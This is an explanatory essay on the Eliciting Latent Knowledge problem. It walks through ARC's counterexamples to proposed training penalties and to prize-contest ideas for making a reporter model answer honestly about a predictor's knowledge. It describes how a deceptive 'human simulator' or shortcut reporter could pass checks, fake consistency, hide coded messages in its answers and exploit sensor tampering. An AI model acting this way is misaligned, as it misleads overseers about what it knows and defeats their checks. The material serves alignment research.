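Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are footage from two different hours, and both always show a diamond, but in one scene out of 1,000 it is a fake. Given either hour's footage, the uncertainty about the real diamond averages about 0.011 bits. If mediation holds exactly, the theorem limits the uncertainty left by the predictor's variable to about 0.023 bits. But a variable with no information about the real diamond would leave only about 0.011 bits, so it could satisfy the guarantee without revealing any of the thefts.

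This does not show that the translation is missing. ELK assumes that the predictor tracks the theft, and its net may do so whether or not a theorem guarantees it. The theorem also does not provide a way to find a translation that exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do "the hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Whether people would recognize the right translation

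The builder also objects that people might recognize the right translation when they saw it. They may have been unable to discover the predictor's net through science, but now they have it in front of them and can watch it work.

Christiano and colleagues make a good case that people might recognize a correct translation of an unfamiliar model into everyday terms. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the results into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules unaided. With the code, we might find within a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday objects, and it might then be obvious that we were right. If people could reliably recognize a correct translation, developers could use those judgments to define a loss for training a reporter.

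"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" asks for a description of how people would recognize the right translation for any net the breaker might propose, not just the possibility that they could. The procedure could be far too slow to use in practice, as long as there is a convincing argument that a team of people or AI assistants would succeed with enough time.

There is good evidence that checking whether a proposed translation fits the network's behavior is not enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers propose a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal state, then alter that state and see whether the output changes as the algorithm would require. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network perfectly to any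 algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments with non-linear maps, the match was over 80 percent accurate even for untrained networks with random weights.

A translation can therefore pass such a test because the map is powerful enough to supply the algorithm itself. Christiano and colleagues foresaw a similar danger in trying to read a model's knowledge from its internals. In the hardest cases, the correct translation is more complicated than the predictor, so a reporter could easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

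The result does not fully refute the objection, because it concerns maps of unlimited complexity, and people would have reason to distrust a map much larger than the net it was supposed to explain. In the experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, which suggests that simplicity can help distinguish a real correspondence from an invented one.

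The objection seems strong in the Game of Life world, where the translation of D is a small pattern of cells whose movement explains the counts people see. It is much weaker for the messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues most. In those cases the right translation may be enormous, so people could not reject a false one for being large.

Clear questions let people test a translation on many easy scenes, but the human simulator passes those tests too. To tell the reporters apart, people would have to look at how each one reaches its answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that people would check whether interpretations of different parts of the model fit together, and judge which interpretation was less likely to rely on invented concepts. If developers could define those judgments completely, they could use them as a regularizer, which Christiano and colleagues think would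 be a plausible solution to ELK.

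## Counterexamples to penalties on complexity and computation

People may struggle to define what makes one translation more natural than another, but a program can easily measure a reporter's size or how long it takes to answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a regularizer that uses such measurements. Bad reporters can give the right answers in training, so a penalty that excludes them probably has to depend on how a reporter works inside, not only on its answers.

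Such a penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

*L*(*r*) + λ*R*(*r*).

*L*(*r*) is the reporter's loss on the labeled questions, as before. *R*(*r*) measures the property that developers want to discourage, and λ is a positive number that sets its weight (0.1 in the pseudocode Christiano and colleagues give). With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same *L*, so the one with the lower *R* has the lower sum, even if λ is tiny. If λ is very large, the lowest sum might belong to a third reporter that answers badly but has an even lower *R*.

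The builder needs a quantity that is always lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator, and the breaker looks for a predictor for which it is higher.

### A penalty on complexity

The human simulator has to contain a description of the whole human Bayes net, a procedure for reasoning with it, and a way to read the predicted footage. The direct translator needs only the functions that pick out each human concept in the predictor's net. It does not have to describe how diamonds, thieves and cameras affect one another, because the predictor already models this. This suggests that the direct translator is simpler and would be favored by a penalty on complexity.

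Such penalties include weight decay, which pushes a model's parameters toward zero, and early stopping, which ends training before they have changed much. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the squared parameters in their pseudocode, although they doubt it is the most realistic choice. They leave the details open because they think essentially all of these penalties fail in the same way.

The breaker's counterexample is a very large predictor. The complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human net, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. But the direct translator has to connect the human net to the predictor's net, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complicated that connection could get.

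They illustrate this with a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the reporter needs a rule for which bodies make up a person. If it represents the room as molecules, the reporter also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body. Atoms and then fields may each add another layer of rules. Eventually, the rules could be longer than a complete description of how a person would guess the number from the footage.

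Christiano and colleagues do not find this example particularly realistic, and it cannot go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect, and they think translation might already be quite complex for the deep learning models of 2021. The counterexample does not apply to every predictor, though. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the proposals submitted to its contest, says that direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions when the predictor is simple enough.

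The human simulator might incur an even smaller penalty than this comparison suggests. A predictor that forecasts footage of people needs some model of how they think, and the reporter could reuse it. Developers could try to prevent this, but the reporter might build its own model of people, which could still be simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues focus on this second possibility because they expect it to be harder to rule out.

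### Training a reporter for one question

ARC tried to strengthen the complexity penalty by restricting the number of questions. A direct translator for one question, or one small class of questions, would need to translate only a few concepts. Christiano and colleagues argue that the restriction would simplify the human simulator much less, because the simulator needs the entire human model to answer any question well.

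Suppose, with invented figures, that describing the human net and how to reason with it takes 50 million bits. The net contains 1,000 concepts, and each takes *b* bits to translate. A direct translator for all of them is simpler than the human simulator when *b* is below 50,000. If one question involves only five concepts, a translator for that question is simpler when *b* is below 10 million. With the restriction, the direct translator therefore remains simpler for mismatches up to 200 times as severe.

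The breaker can still choose a predictor for which *b* is 20 million, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that translation eventually becomes more complex than imitation even for a single narrow category of questions. The restriction may also help less than in this example, because if a reporter could imitate people's beliefs about diamonds with only part of the human net, the restriction would make the human simulator simpler too.

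The few-questions restriction therefore fails as a worst-case solution, but it could matter a great deal in practice. That depends on how large *b* is for real predictors, which the counterexample does not establish.

Asking only clear questions does not limit *b* either. The length of the translation depends on how the predictor represents the diamond, and "Is the diamond in the room?" is equally clear whether the predictor uses one node or a billion. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that a familiar object has a translation, but not that it is short. Under the checkable-case restriction, the complexity penalty may still select the human simulator, but the simulator is harmless in those cases.

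### The Game of Life model

ARC's toy world in the Game of Life shows why translation takes extra work. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block.

The predictor has learned the true rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid. As observations arrive, it discards the histories that would have produced different counts and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. To forecast the next counts, it draws one of the remaining histories and reads the counts from it.

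People reason in the same way about histories of objects instead of cells. Christiano and colleagues give them these object types:

| Type | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | An active object turns stable in 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | An active object decays to A in 5% of steps |
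| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | An active object decays to B in 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | An active object decays to C in 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | An active object emits a D in 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | An active object emits an E in 0.1% of steps |

Each lettered type corresponds to a precise pattern of cells. Type D is what players of the Game of Life call a glider.

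Suppose someone asks for the probability that a certain place contains a D at a certain time. Write *P*(*h*) for the probability the predictor gives to a history *h* of the grid. The two reporters answer as follows:

- The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D. It adds up *P*(*h*) over all the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time.
- The human simulator reduces each history to its block counts, works out how probable a D would seem to someone who saw those counts, and averages the results: Σ *P*(*h*) *P*ₕ(D | counts of *h*).

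If the predictor assigns probability 1 to some other arrangement of cells producing the counts of a moving D, the direct translator outputs 0. The human simulator outputs a high probability because the counts exactly match those of a moving D. This is a simplified version of the case in which a working camera films a fake diamond.

Christiano and colleagues assume that reading counts off a grid and finding an object in a human-style history are both easy. The comparison is then between the direct translator's dictionary of cell patterns and the human simulator's description of how objects behave.

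The dictionary entry for a real glider is tiny. The pattern fits in a three-by-three box of cells, so nine bits can record which cells are alive at one stage of its movement. But if D were a moving pattern in a box of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, recording it cell by cell would take a million bits. In the people's description, the entry under "live cells" would change from 5 to a number with several more digits, and the rest could stay much the same.

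Christiano and colleagues make this argument for objects in general. The dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns, while the description of the objects' behavior grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator could therefore be more complex than the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about computation time. To confirm that a D is present, the direct translator compares every cell in the pattern with the grid, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator compares counts with possible histories of objects. They assume that people see the world in larger blocks when the objects are larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly.

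Both arguments depend on how much of a pattern the direct translator needs. A regular pattern might have a short description, however many cells it contains. Clear questions might also help, because a reporter that only has to tell a D from an ordinary background could almost rule out a chance match by checking a hundred of the D's million cells. The breaker can respond by adding decoys that differ from a D in only a few cells, or by choosing concepts with no such shortcut. ARC lists, as one of the features that make ELK hard, that a single node of the human net can depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's whole net.

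The toy model therefore makes it credible that the counterexample could occur, but it offers little evidence that translating "diamond" would take this much computation in a real network. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the same toy model to explore a later approach, which looks for the reason behind correlations in a model's output.

### A penalty on computation time

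The human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator may be able to look the answer up in the predictor's state. Developers could exploit this difference by penalizing the reporter for each operation it performs, or by capping the number of operations. They would calculate that number from the reporter's architecture and input instead of timing it, so that they could use gradient descent to reduce the number.

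A very large predictor seems to defeat this penalty too. Christiano and colleagues imagine a net with 10¹³ nodes, in which almost any answer depends on a great many of them. Looking at so many nodes takes a lot of computation, even if the reporter does very little with each. If the human simulator's computation stayed constant, it would be the faster reporter whenever the predictor was big enough.

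But the human simulator's work can increase. When a trusted operator stages scenes that fool an observer, the simulator gets the labels right only if it reasons as thoroughly as it can, which may be very hard. Drawing a random scene from a Bayes net is easy, because one can start with the nodes that depend on nothing else and work forward. Inferring what caused the footage is much harder, because the reporter has to find the best of what may be a huge number of possible explanations.

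The predictor has already done this search to make its forecast. The direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to search again in the human net. A more powerful predictor can solve harder problems of this kind, so the work the direct translator saves may grow along with the work of translating. The direct translator could then need less computation than the human simulator at every predictor size.

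The breaker replies that the training questions may never require a difficult search. Even a difficult search may not help the builder. Christiano and colleagues point out that both reporters could fail to decrypt an encrypted text, so the direct translator would have no advantage. A useful training scene must be hard to work out from the footage, but the predictor must have worked it out and someone must know the right answer.

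To illustrate how much a few such scenes could matter, suppose the human simulator uses a million operations on an easy scene and 10 billion on a hard one, while the direct translator uses 100 million on either.

| Share of hard scenes in training (invented) | Human simulator, average operations | Direct translator, average operations | Faster reporter |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 1 million | 100 million | Human simulator |
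| 0.5% | 51 million | 100 million | Human simulator |
| 1% | 101 million | 100 million | Direct translator |
| 10% | 1,001 million | 100 million | Direct translator |

In this example, 1 percent of the training data determines which reporter the penalty favors. The breaker could make the penalty favor the human simulator again by making the predictor so large that translation takes a trillion operations. The builder would then need scenes that require even more computation from the human simulator.

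The builder also has to rule out reporters that fall between the human simulator and the direct translator. One might copy a single useful result from the predictor, such as which weakness in the camera the operator exploited, and do the rest of its reasoning as a person would. It would avoid the long search without becoming honest in general. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that direct translation be an efficient way to save computation time and that no other change to the human simulator save more.

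Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as much more hopeful than their earlier ones, and they leave the search for a suitable dataset to further research. ARC's call for proposals describes the pessimistic assumption as one about human ingenuity, namely that people cannot think of questions that force the human simulator into hard inference. It adds that an algorithm designer might find a trick for generating them. Christiano and colleagues had no good method for doing so. If they had to manage a powerful AI at short notice, they would ask highly skilled people to invent scenes as hard as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knew what had happened.

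In a familiar scene, a viewer can tell what happened without much searching, and so can a reporter that imitates the viewer. Training only on such scenes may therefore remove the problems that would have made honesty the faster policy. The restriction makes the labels reliable, but it would then also favor the human simulator. This is an inference from the argument about computation. Christiano and colleagues do not draw it, and no one has shown it by experiment. It applies only when the predictor is large enough that translation takes more computation than imitating a viewer of an easy scene.

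The clear-question restriction avoids this drawback because a question such as "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" can be clear even when the scene takes enormous effort to work out. Developers can therefore keep the hard scenes and still ask only clear questions. This leaves the builder a way to defeat the counterexample, although clear questions alone are not enough.

With only one question, the direct translator has fewer nodes to look up, but the number can still grow with the predictor. Restricting the questions might also leave fewer hard training problems, because developers have fewer things to ask about. If the reporter is used only in checkable cases, the human simulator is still harmless. But if the owner also trains only on checkable scenes and later relies on the reporter elsewhere, she may have trained the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

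### A penalty on late variables

The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last because it must first determine whether a thief takes the diamond. A reporter that depends on the finished footage to answer a question about the diamond therefore looks suspicious.

To exploit this, Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. The penalty for each question is

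*R* = *C*(*S*) + *C*ᵣ,

where *S* is the set of activations the reporter reads, *C*(*S*) is all the computation the predictor needs to produce them, and *C*ᵣ is the reporter's own computation. Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the rest of the calculation itself for free.

In ARC's pseudocode, the reporter receives the inputs and the random numbers from which the predictor generates a possible scene, but not the predictor's conclusions, so it has to recompute whatever it needs. Later variables take longer to recompute, so an ordinary penalty on computation time also penalizes the reporter for using them.

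Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later the screen rips, and the viewer realizes what has happened. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because the viewer's belief depends on that, so in this case the penalty favors the direct translator.

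The breaker looks for scenes in which the viewer's belief can be predicted before the actual outcome can. Suppose a very competent robber begins by tampering with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and he will go through with the theft only if he can do it without leaving any clue. After the tampering, it is still unclear whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that the viewer will not believe he has taken it.

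A reporter that is penalized for each variable it reads can exploit this. It reads the predictor's variables in order and looks for any argument that settles the answer, perhaps using a faster and less accurate model of what will happen next. An honest reporter would answer "yes" only after finding an argument that the diamond will be in the room, but this one also answers "yes" if it finds an argument that the viewer will believe it is there. If the penalty for each further variable is very large, even a small chance of stopping early can justify a long search for such an argument.

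With invented figures, let the predictor need 100 units of computation to finish the footage. In the first scene it establishes the theft after 40 units. In the second it establishes the tampering after 20 and the theft after 60. Leaving out the reporters' own computation, they compare as follows:

| Reporter | Screen that later rips | Tampering first, then an undetectable theft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "No" after 40 units | "No" after 60 units |
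| Human simulator | "No" after 100 units | "Yes" after 100 units |
| Shortcut reporter | "No" after 40 units | "Yes" after 20 units |

The penalty eliminates the original human simulator, but it can favor a shortcut reporter that is honest about the first theft and wrong about the second. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's own actions might tamper in the second way, since that may be the only kind of tampering for which this reporter says the diamond is safe. A search for plans with reassuring answers would then select it.

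Training can produce the shortcut reporter without ever rewarding a false answer. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera in the same way but leaves the diamond where it is. The viewer believes the diamond is safe, and the label "yes" is correct. The direct translator needs 60 units of computation to reach this answer, while the shortcut reporter needs only 20. Where belief and truth always agree, as they do in familiar training scenes, the shortcut reporter uses less computation and loses no accuracy.

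Better training data would not rule out every such shortcut. The breaker could describe a shortcut that predicts what the best-informed people would believe, along with an attack that even those people would miss.

The counterexample concerns one clear question about one diamond, so it still applies under both the clear-question and the few-questions restrictions. It no longer applies under the checkable-case restriction, because if the owner can work out where the diamond is, a reporter that predicts her conclusion early gives her the right answer sooner.

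Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest proposed other ways to limit what the reporter reads. Some would penalize the number of activations it used, or train a second model to reconstruct the footage from those activations and penalize the reporter if that model succeeded. ARC points out that the reporter can still choose different activations for different scenes. In some scenes, the activations that reveal what a person will believe may carry a lower penalty than those that reveal the truth, which gives a counterexample with the same structure.

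Developers could instead require the reporter to read the same few activations every time. This might work in the Game of Life, because a question about one place and time depends on a fixed neighborhood of the simulated grid. But another predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, and write each new claim wherever there was room. The claim about the diamond could then be in a different place in every scene, so a reporter that always read the same activations would miss it.

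Despite these counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues think penalties on computation and late variables give direct translation a meaningful advantage. In the tampering story, the shortcut reporter still uses direct translation when it cannot find a quicker argument. If training produced such a reporter, developers might be able to extract the honest part.

Christiano and colleagues propose to do this with imitative generalization. People with AI assistants would play the training game themselves and learn both the direct translation and the shortcuts that lower the penalty. To get honest answers, they would then use the translation without the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that better penalties would usually lead even a bad reporter to rely on direct translation internally. People would also need to learn the shortcuts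 in a form they could recognize and remove, which might take more resources than training a reporter that uses them.

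## Counterexamples to consistency checks and to the prize proposals

Penalties on complexity and computation can fail because translating a large predictor may take more work than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to make the direct translator's dependence on the predictor an advantage.

### A penalty on fitting many predictors

A direct translator is tailored to one particular predictor. For example, it might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value. That works only if those nodes represent what the translator assumes, and many changes to the predictor's net would make its answers meaningless. The human simulator needs only the nodes for the footage and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

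Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a penalty based on the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with. A reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage. Nobody can count such predictors directly, so the method estimates how hard they are to find. It searches for the simplest alternative predictor *p*′ that fits the reporter *r*, and compares it with the real predictor *p*:

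*R*(*r*) = *J*(*p*) − *J*(*p*′) + ‖*r*‖².

*J* is a predictor's complexity plus a measure of how badly the predictor fits the reporter, and ‖*r*‖² is the reporter's complexity. If the reporter fits almost anything, *p*′ can be very simple and the penalty is large. If the reporter fits only *p*, the first two terms cancel. The plausibility check has to cover conditional probabilities as well as single answers, because otherwise the simplest alternative is a predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens.

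The idea is natural because anyone who knows the human model and has the dictionary already knows a lot about the predictor. The dictionary therefore helps to describe the predictor, so the predictor and the direct translator together might need fewer parameters than the predictor and the human simulator.

The breaker replies with a reporter that memorizes its predictor. Before each answer, the reporter compares a random part of the predictor with its stored description. If they differ, it outputs nonsense; otherwise, it answers as the human simulator would. The reporter works with only that predictor, and the spot check takes very little computation.

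It does need room to store the description. As an invented example, suppose the human simulator takes 50 million bits and the dictionary takes 100 million. Suppose also that the dictionary fits no other predictor, while the ordinary human simulator fits every predictor of the same size. The totals below add each reporter's size to its penalty for fitting other predictors.

| Length of the predictor's description | Direct translator | Human simulator | Memorizing reporter |
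|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 million bits | 100 million | 250 million | 250 million |
| 1 million bits | 100 million | 51 million | 51 million |

In this simplified accounting, memorizing the predictor adds as much to the reporter's size as it removes from the penalty. Memorizing would help the bad reporter more if developers penalized computation time instead of size. In either case, the direct translator loses its advantage when the predictor has a short description.

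A predictor with a short description can still have an enormous net if the same rules apply everywhere. In the Game of Life, three rules govern every cell, however large the grid. A predictor of the real world would also need information about the starting conditions, including a great deal about human psychology, which might make a short description impossible. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the human simulator helps to describe the human part of the predictor just as well as the direct translator does, but they do not consider the question completely settled.

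Christiano and colleagues think the penalty has significant promise when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they consider typical. For simple predictors, they suggest shortening the dictionary. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, the builder may not know which arrangement of quarks makes a diamond, but he knows that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. The reporter could store a few such facts and search for a function of the quarks that fits them. But the human simulator fits those facts too, so the search has to exclude it, and they do not know whether a simple rule could do that.

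The clear-question restriction does not affect the memorizing reporter. Its spot check is unrelated to the question, and after a hidden theft the reporter answers "yes" when the right answer is plainly "no".

### Comparing answers across scenes

A reporter's answers may look odd when compared, even if each is plausible by itself. If the vault takes nearly the same actions in two scenes, but the reporter describes tampering only in the one where a person could see it, developers would have reason to suspect a human simulator.

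Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over a certain range of scenes, the vault stops him 1 percent of the time, and another 1 percent of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2 percent of the time.

In some scenes, the vault's actions have an innocuous-looking property *X*. For example, the vault might keep accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the probability of tampering in these scenes at 49 percent. A person can notice *X* but does not see why it matters, and still puts the probability at 1 percent. Both give the vault a 1 percent chance of really stopping the robber.

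The human simulator's answers follow from these numbers:

- The predictor expects the diamond to look safe in about 49 + 1 = 50 percent of scenes with *X*. The human simulator takes its footage from the predictor, so it also sees a safe diamond in half of them.
- A person who sees a safe diamond has two explanations, tampering and a successful defense. Each had a 1 percent chance beforehand, so each now has a probability of about 1/(1 + 1) = 50 percent.
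- Over all scenes with *X*, the human simulator therefore reports tampering with probability 50% × 50% = 25 percent, and a safe diamond with probability 25 percent.

A person rarely believes both explanations, because either alone explains the footage. If the two are independent in the human model, both occur with probability 1% × 1% = 0.01%. That is about 0.5% of the cases in which the person expects the diamond to look safe. Since the diamond looks safe in half of the scenes with *X*, the human simulator reports both in about 0.25% of them.

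| Given *X* | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two answers were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The direct translator's two answers are unrelated, but the human simulator's have a correlation of about −0.32. A real vault might have resources for only one of the two actions, so honest answers could be negatively correlated too. The human simulator would still make the correlation more negative whenever the diamond looks safe more often than people expect, and less negative whenever it looks safe less often. Developers can tell which case applies by comparing people's expectations with the predicted footage, and then penalize the corresponding correlation.

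This check works only because people misjudge *X*. In scenes they understand completely, their probabilities match the predictor's and the correlation the check relies on disappears, so developers who used it only on familiar scenes would learn nothing. The few-questions restriction can also prevent the check, because a reporter that answers only one question gives no second answer to compare. The clear-question restriction doesn't interfere, since "Did the vault tamper with the camera?" and "Is the diamond safe?" are both clear.

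### How a bad reporter could fake consistency

Consistency checks across scenes might make honesty the policy that requires the least computation. The human simulator considers one scene at a time, whereas a reporter that has to look consistent may need to consider a vast number of other scenes that developers could ask about. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. An examiner with little computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two powerful provers separately than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the other has been asked, so they can't easily keep false answers consistent.

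The breaker's reporter starts with the human simulator's probabilities. It searches for properties such as *X* that would produce a suspicious correlation and adjusts its answers to offset it, without changing the footage they imply. In the example, it could report tampering in 29.3 percent of scenes with *X*, a safe diamond in 29.3 percent, and both in 8.6 percent. The answers would be uncorrelated, since 29.3% × 29.3% = 8.6%. They would still explain why the diamond looks safe in half of these scenes, since 29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6 = 50. But the vault protects the diamond in only 1 percent of them.

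To adjust its answers correctly, the reporter must determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Running the full predictor on many scenes to determine this could take more computation than honest translation. The breaker therefore assumes that a smaller model can detect the same human errors. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human net has size *N*, this intermediate model has size 2*N*, and the predictor has size 10¹²*N*. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take 1/500,000 as much computation as one run of the predictor.

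They suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If it didn't, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people seem to need other assumptions, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before, to choose between consistent stories. They also argue that cheating depends mostly on the human model, so it doesn't necessarily get much harder as the predictor grows.

Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They only sketch the cheating procedure, and they think a consistency check might exist that gives direct translation a large computational advantage. The counterexample also depends on a suitable intermediate model, which the simple comparison between a large dictionary and a fixed human model does not require. But the cheating reporter might look more consistent than an honest one, because it could push correlations beyond zero in whichever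 direction the check rewards.

### What the prize contest added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it overcame all the counterexamples already listed. A prize therefore meant that the breaker needed a new assumption, not that the proposal solved the problem. ARC admits it made many fuzzy judgment calls, and it found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

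Most of the counterexamples below can produce a false answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" without a borderline case, so the clear-question restriction does not rule them out. The restriction does affect part of the argument about hidden codes and one proposal about imaginary sensors.

Some entrants proposed favoring reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. Their reasoning was that when a real diamond and a hacked camera produce identical footage, only the direct translator's answers differ. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the footage, giving each story the probability a person would assign it. If a viewer thought there was a 1 percent chance of a fake, the reporter would describe a fake in about 1 percent of such scenes, regardless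 of which diamonds were fake, so the variation in its answers contains no useful information about the diamond.

Other entrants tried to recognize the human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behavior. For example, a second model could try to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations, and developers would penalize the reporter if it succeeded. The breaker responds with an obfuscated human simulator, which computes the same answers in a form that is hard to adapt for any other purpose. ARC notes that many researchers consider very strong obfuscation plausible, and that a much weaker kind would be enough here. Obfuscation also defeats a stronger version of the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors, which would extend to reporters that developers could easily modify to do so. Such an obfuscated program could plausibly exist, but it is less clear that gradient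 descent would find one.

### Answers that help another AI

The largest group of winning proposals rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI. That AI might use the answers to guess the predictor's activations, forecast future observations or defend the sensors. Honest answers provide information in a simple form, while random stories might be too hard for the second AI to decode with limited computing power.

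The reporter could hide a code in its answers (steganography) by varying its wording or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. The answers to a thousand such yes-or-no questions could carry up to 1,000 bits. Many entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent.

The breaker then looks for facts that people's observations leave open, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can invent these without contradicting anything people know. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, many facts about the vault are open too. The most efficient code might even use the answer about tampering. ARC regards the reporter's ability to hide a code in a consistent story as a substantive additional assumption, because doing so may require a great deal of computation.

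Restricting developers to clear questions removes some opportunities for a code, because they would no longer ask questions that have no settled answer. They could still ask clear questions that people cannot answer themselves, and those are enough for the counterexample.

### Changing the reporter's access to the predictor

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times, then says it is safe on the tenth. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little.

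But the predictor might describe the world in sentences, where a small change, such as adding the word "not", can greatly change the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too, perhaps more than the human simulator's. A smoother representation might not help, because a small difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later.

Proposals that limit which activations the reporter may read are mostly vulnerable to the same shortcut reporter as the penalty on late variables. One variant gives each of many reporters a random subset of activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not imitation. But if imitation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset large enough for translation will also allow imitation.

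Several entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state into a message with enough information to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. The shortest such message might encode only what a person would believe about those questions, leaving out everything in the predictor that people would find meaningless. ARC is not sure that any model could compute this encoding, because the most naive method lists every possible world. ARC expects the best practical compressor to combine translation with imitation, so the approach might still partly succeed despite this counterexample.

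Abram Demski suggested testing a reporter by intervening on the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changed the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later calculations, and ask a person whether the other answers now made sense. If the answer changed to "the diamond is gone", for example, a scale under the pedestal should show less weight.

The breaker's reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state and answers as a human simulator unless that part changes. When it does change, the reporter treats the change as an encoded instruction, such as "assume the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who makes that assumption. Writing the instruction may be a much smaller change than altering everything that represents the diamond, so the developers' procedure would select that change. The person would then find all the answers sensible.

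### Keeping a reporter honest as the predictor grows

In a more gradual approach, developers would train reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors and penalize each reporter only for its difference from the previous one. Honest translation may be the simplest policy for the first predictor, and if each step is small, updating the translator may be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC relates this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

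The breaker imagines a predictor that acquires an entirely new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks gliders might also start to track individual cells and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell-based forecast has very little weight at first, an honest reporter needs a complete dictionary for it. Adding a human simulator for the cell-based forecast may be simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest about knowledge stored in terms of gliders but not about knowledge stored in terms of cells.

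The predictor might need its own way to translate between gliders and cells, and the reporter could perhaps use it. The breaker has to assume that the predictor gains more by improving the new method directly. Whether real training produces such abrupt additions is an empirical question, and the proposal's practical value depends heavily on the answer.

Another idea was to let the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons with the human model, since the predictor would seemingly have to describe the scene honestly to get useful help. A counterexample is that the predictor could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation whose result determines what happens next. The AI would then carry out that calculation, and the predictor could use the result even though the description had almost nothing to do with the actual room.

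ARC also replied more briefly to several simpler proposals:

| Proposal | Counterexample or difficulty |
|---|---|
| Train on judgments made with more and more care, then extrapolate to the truth | The reporter imitates judges somewhat better than any in training, who still miss some tampering |
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | Realistic simulations are very hard to build, and honesty may not carry over to the real world |
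| Randomly remove parts of the input | The reporter gives the best estimate of a person's answer that the remaining input allows |
| Reward answers that help a person predict the footage | The human simulator's answers fit the person's own model and so help more |
| Keep reporters that agree with one another | Human simulators can also agree, and may be more common than direct translators |

These replies apply even when the question is clear. Familiar situations would be easier to simulate, but developers would still have to show that a reporter trained on them stays honest in unfamiliar ones.

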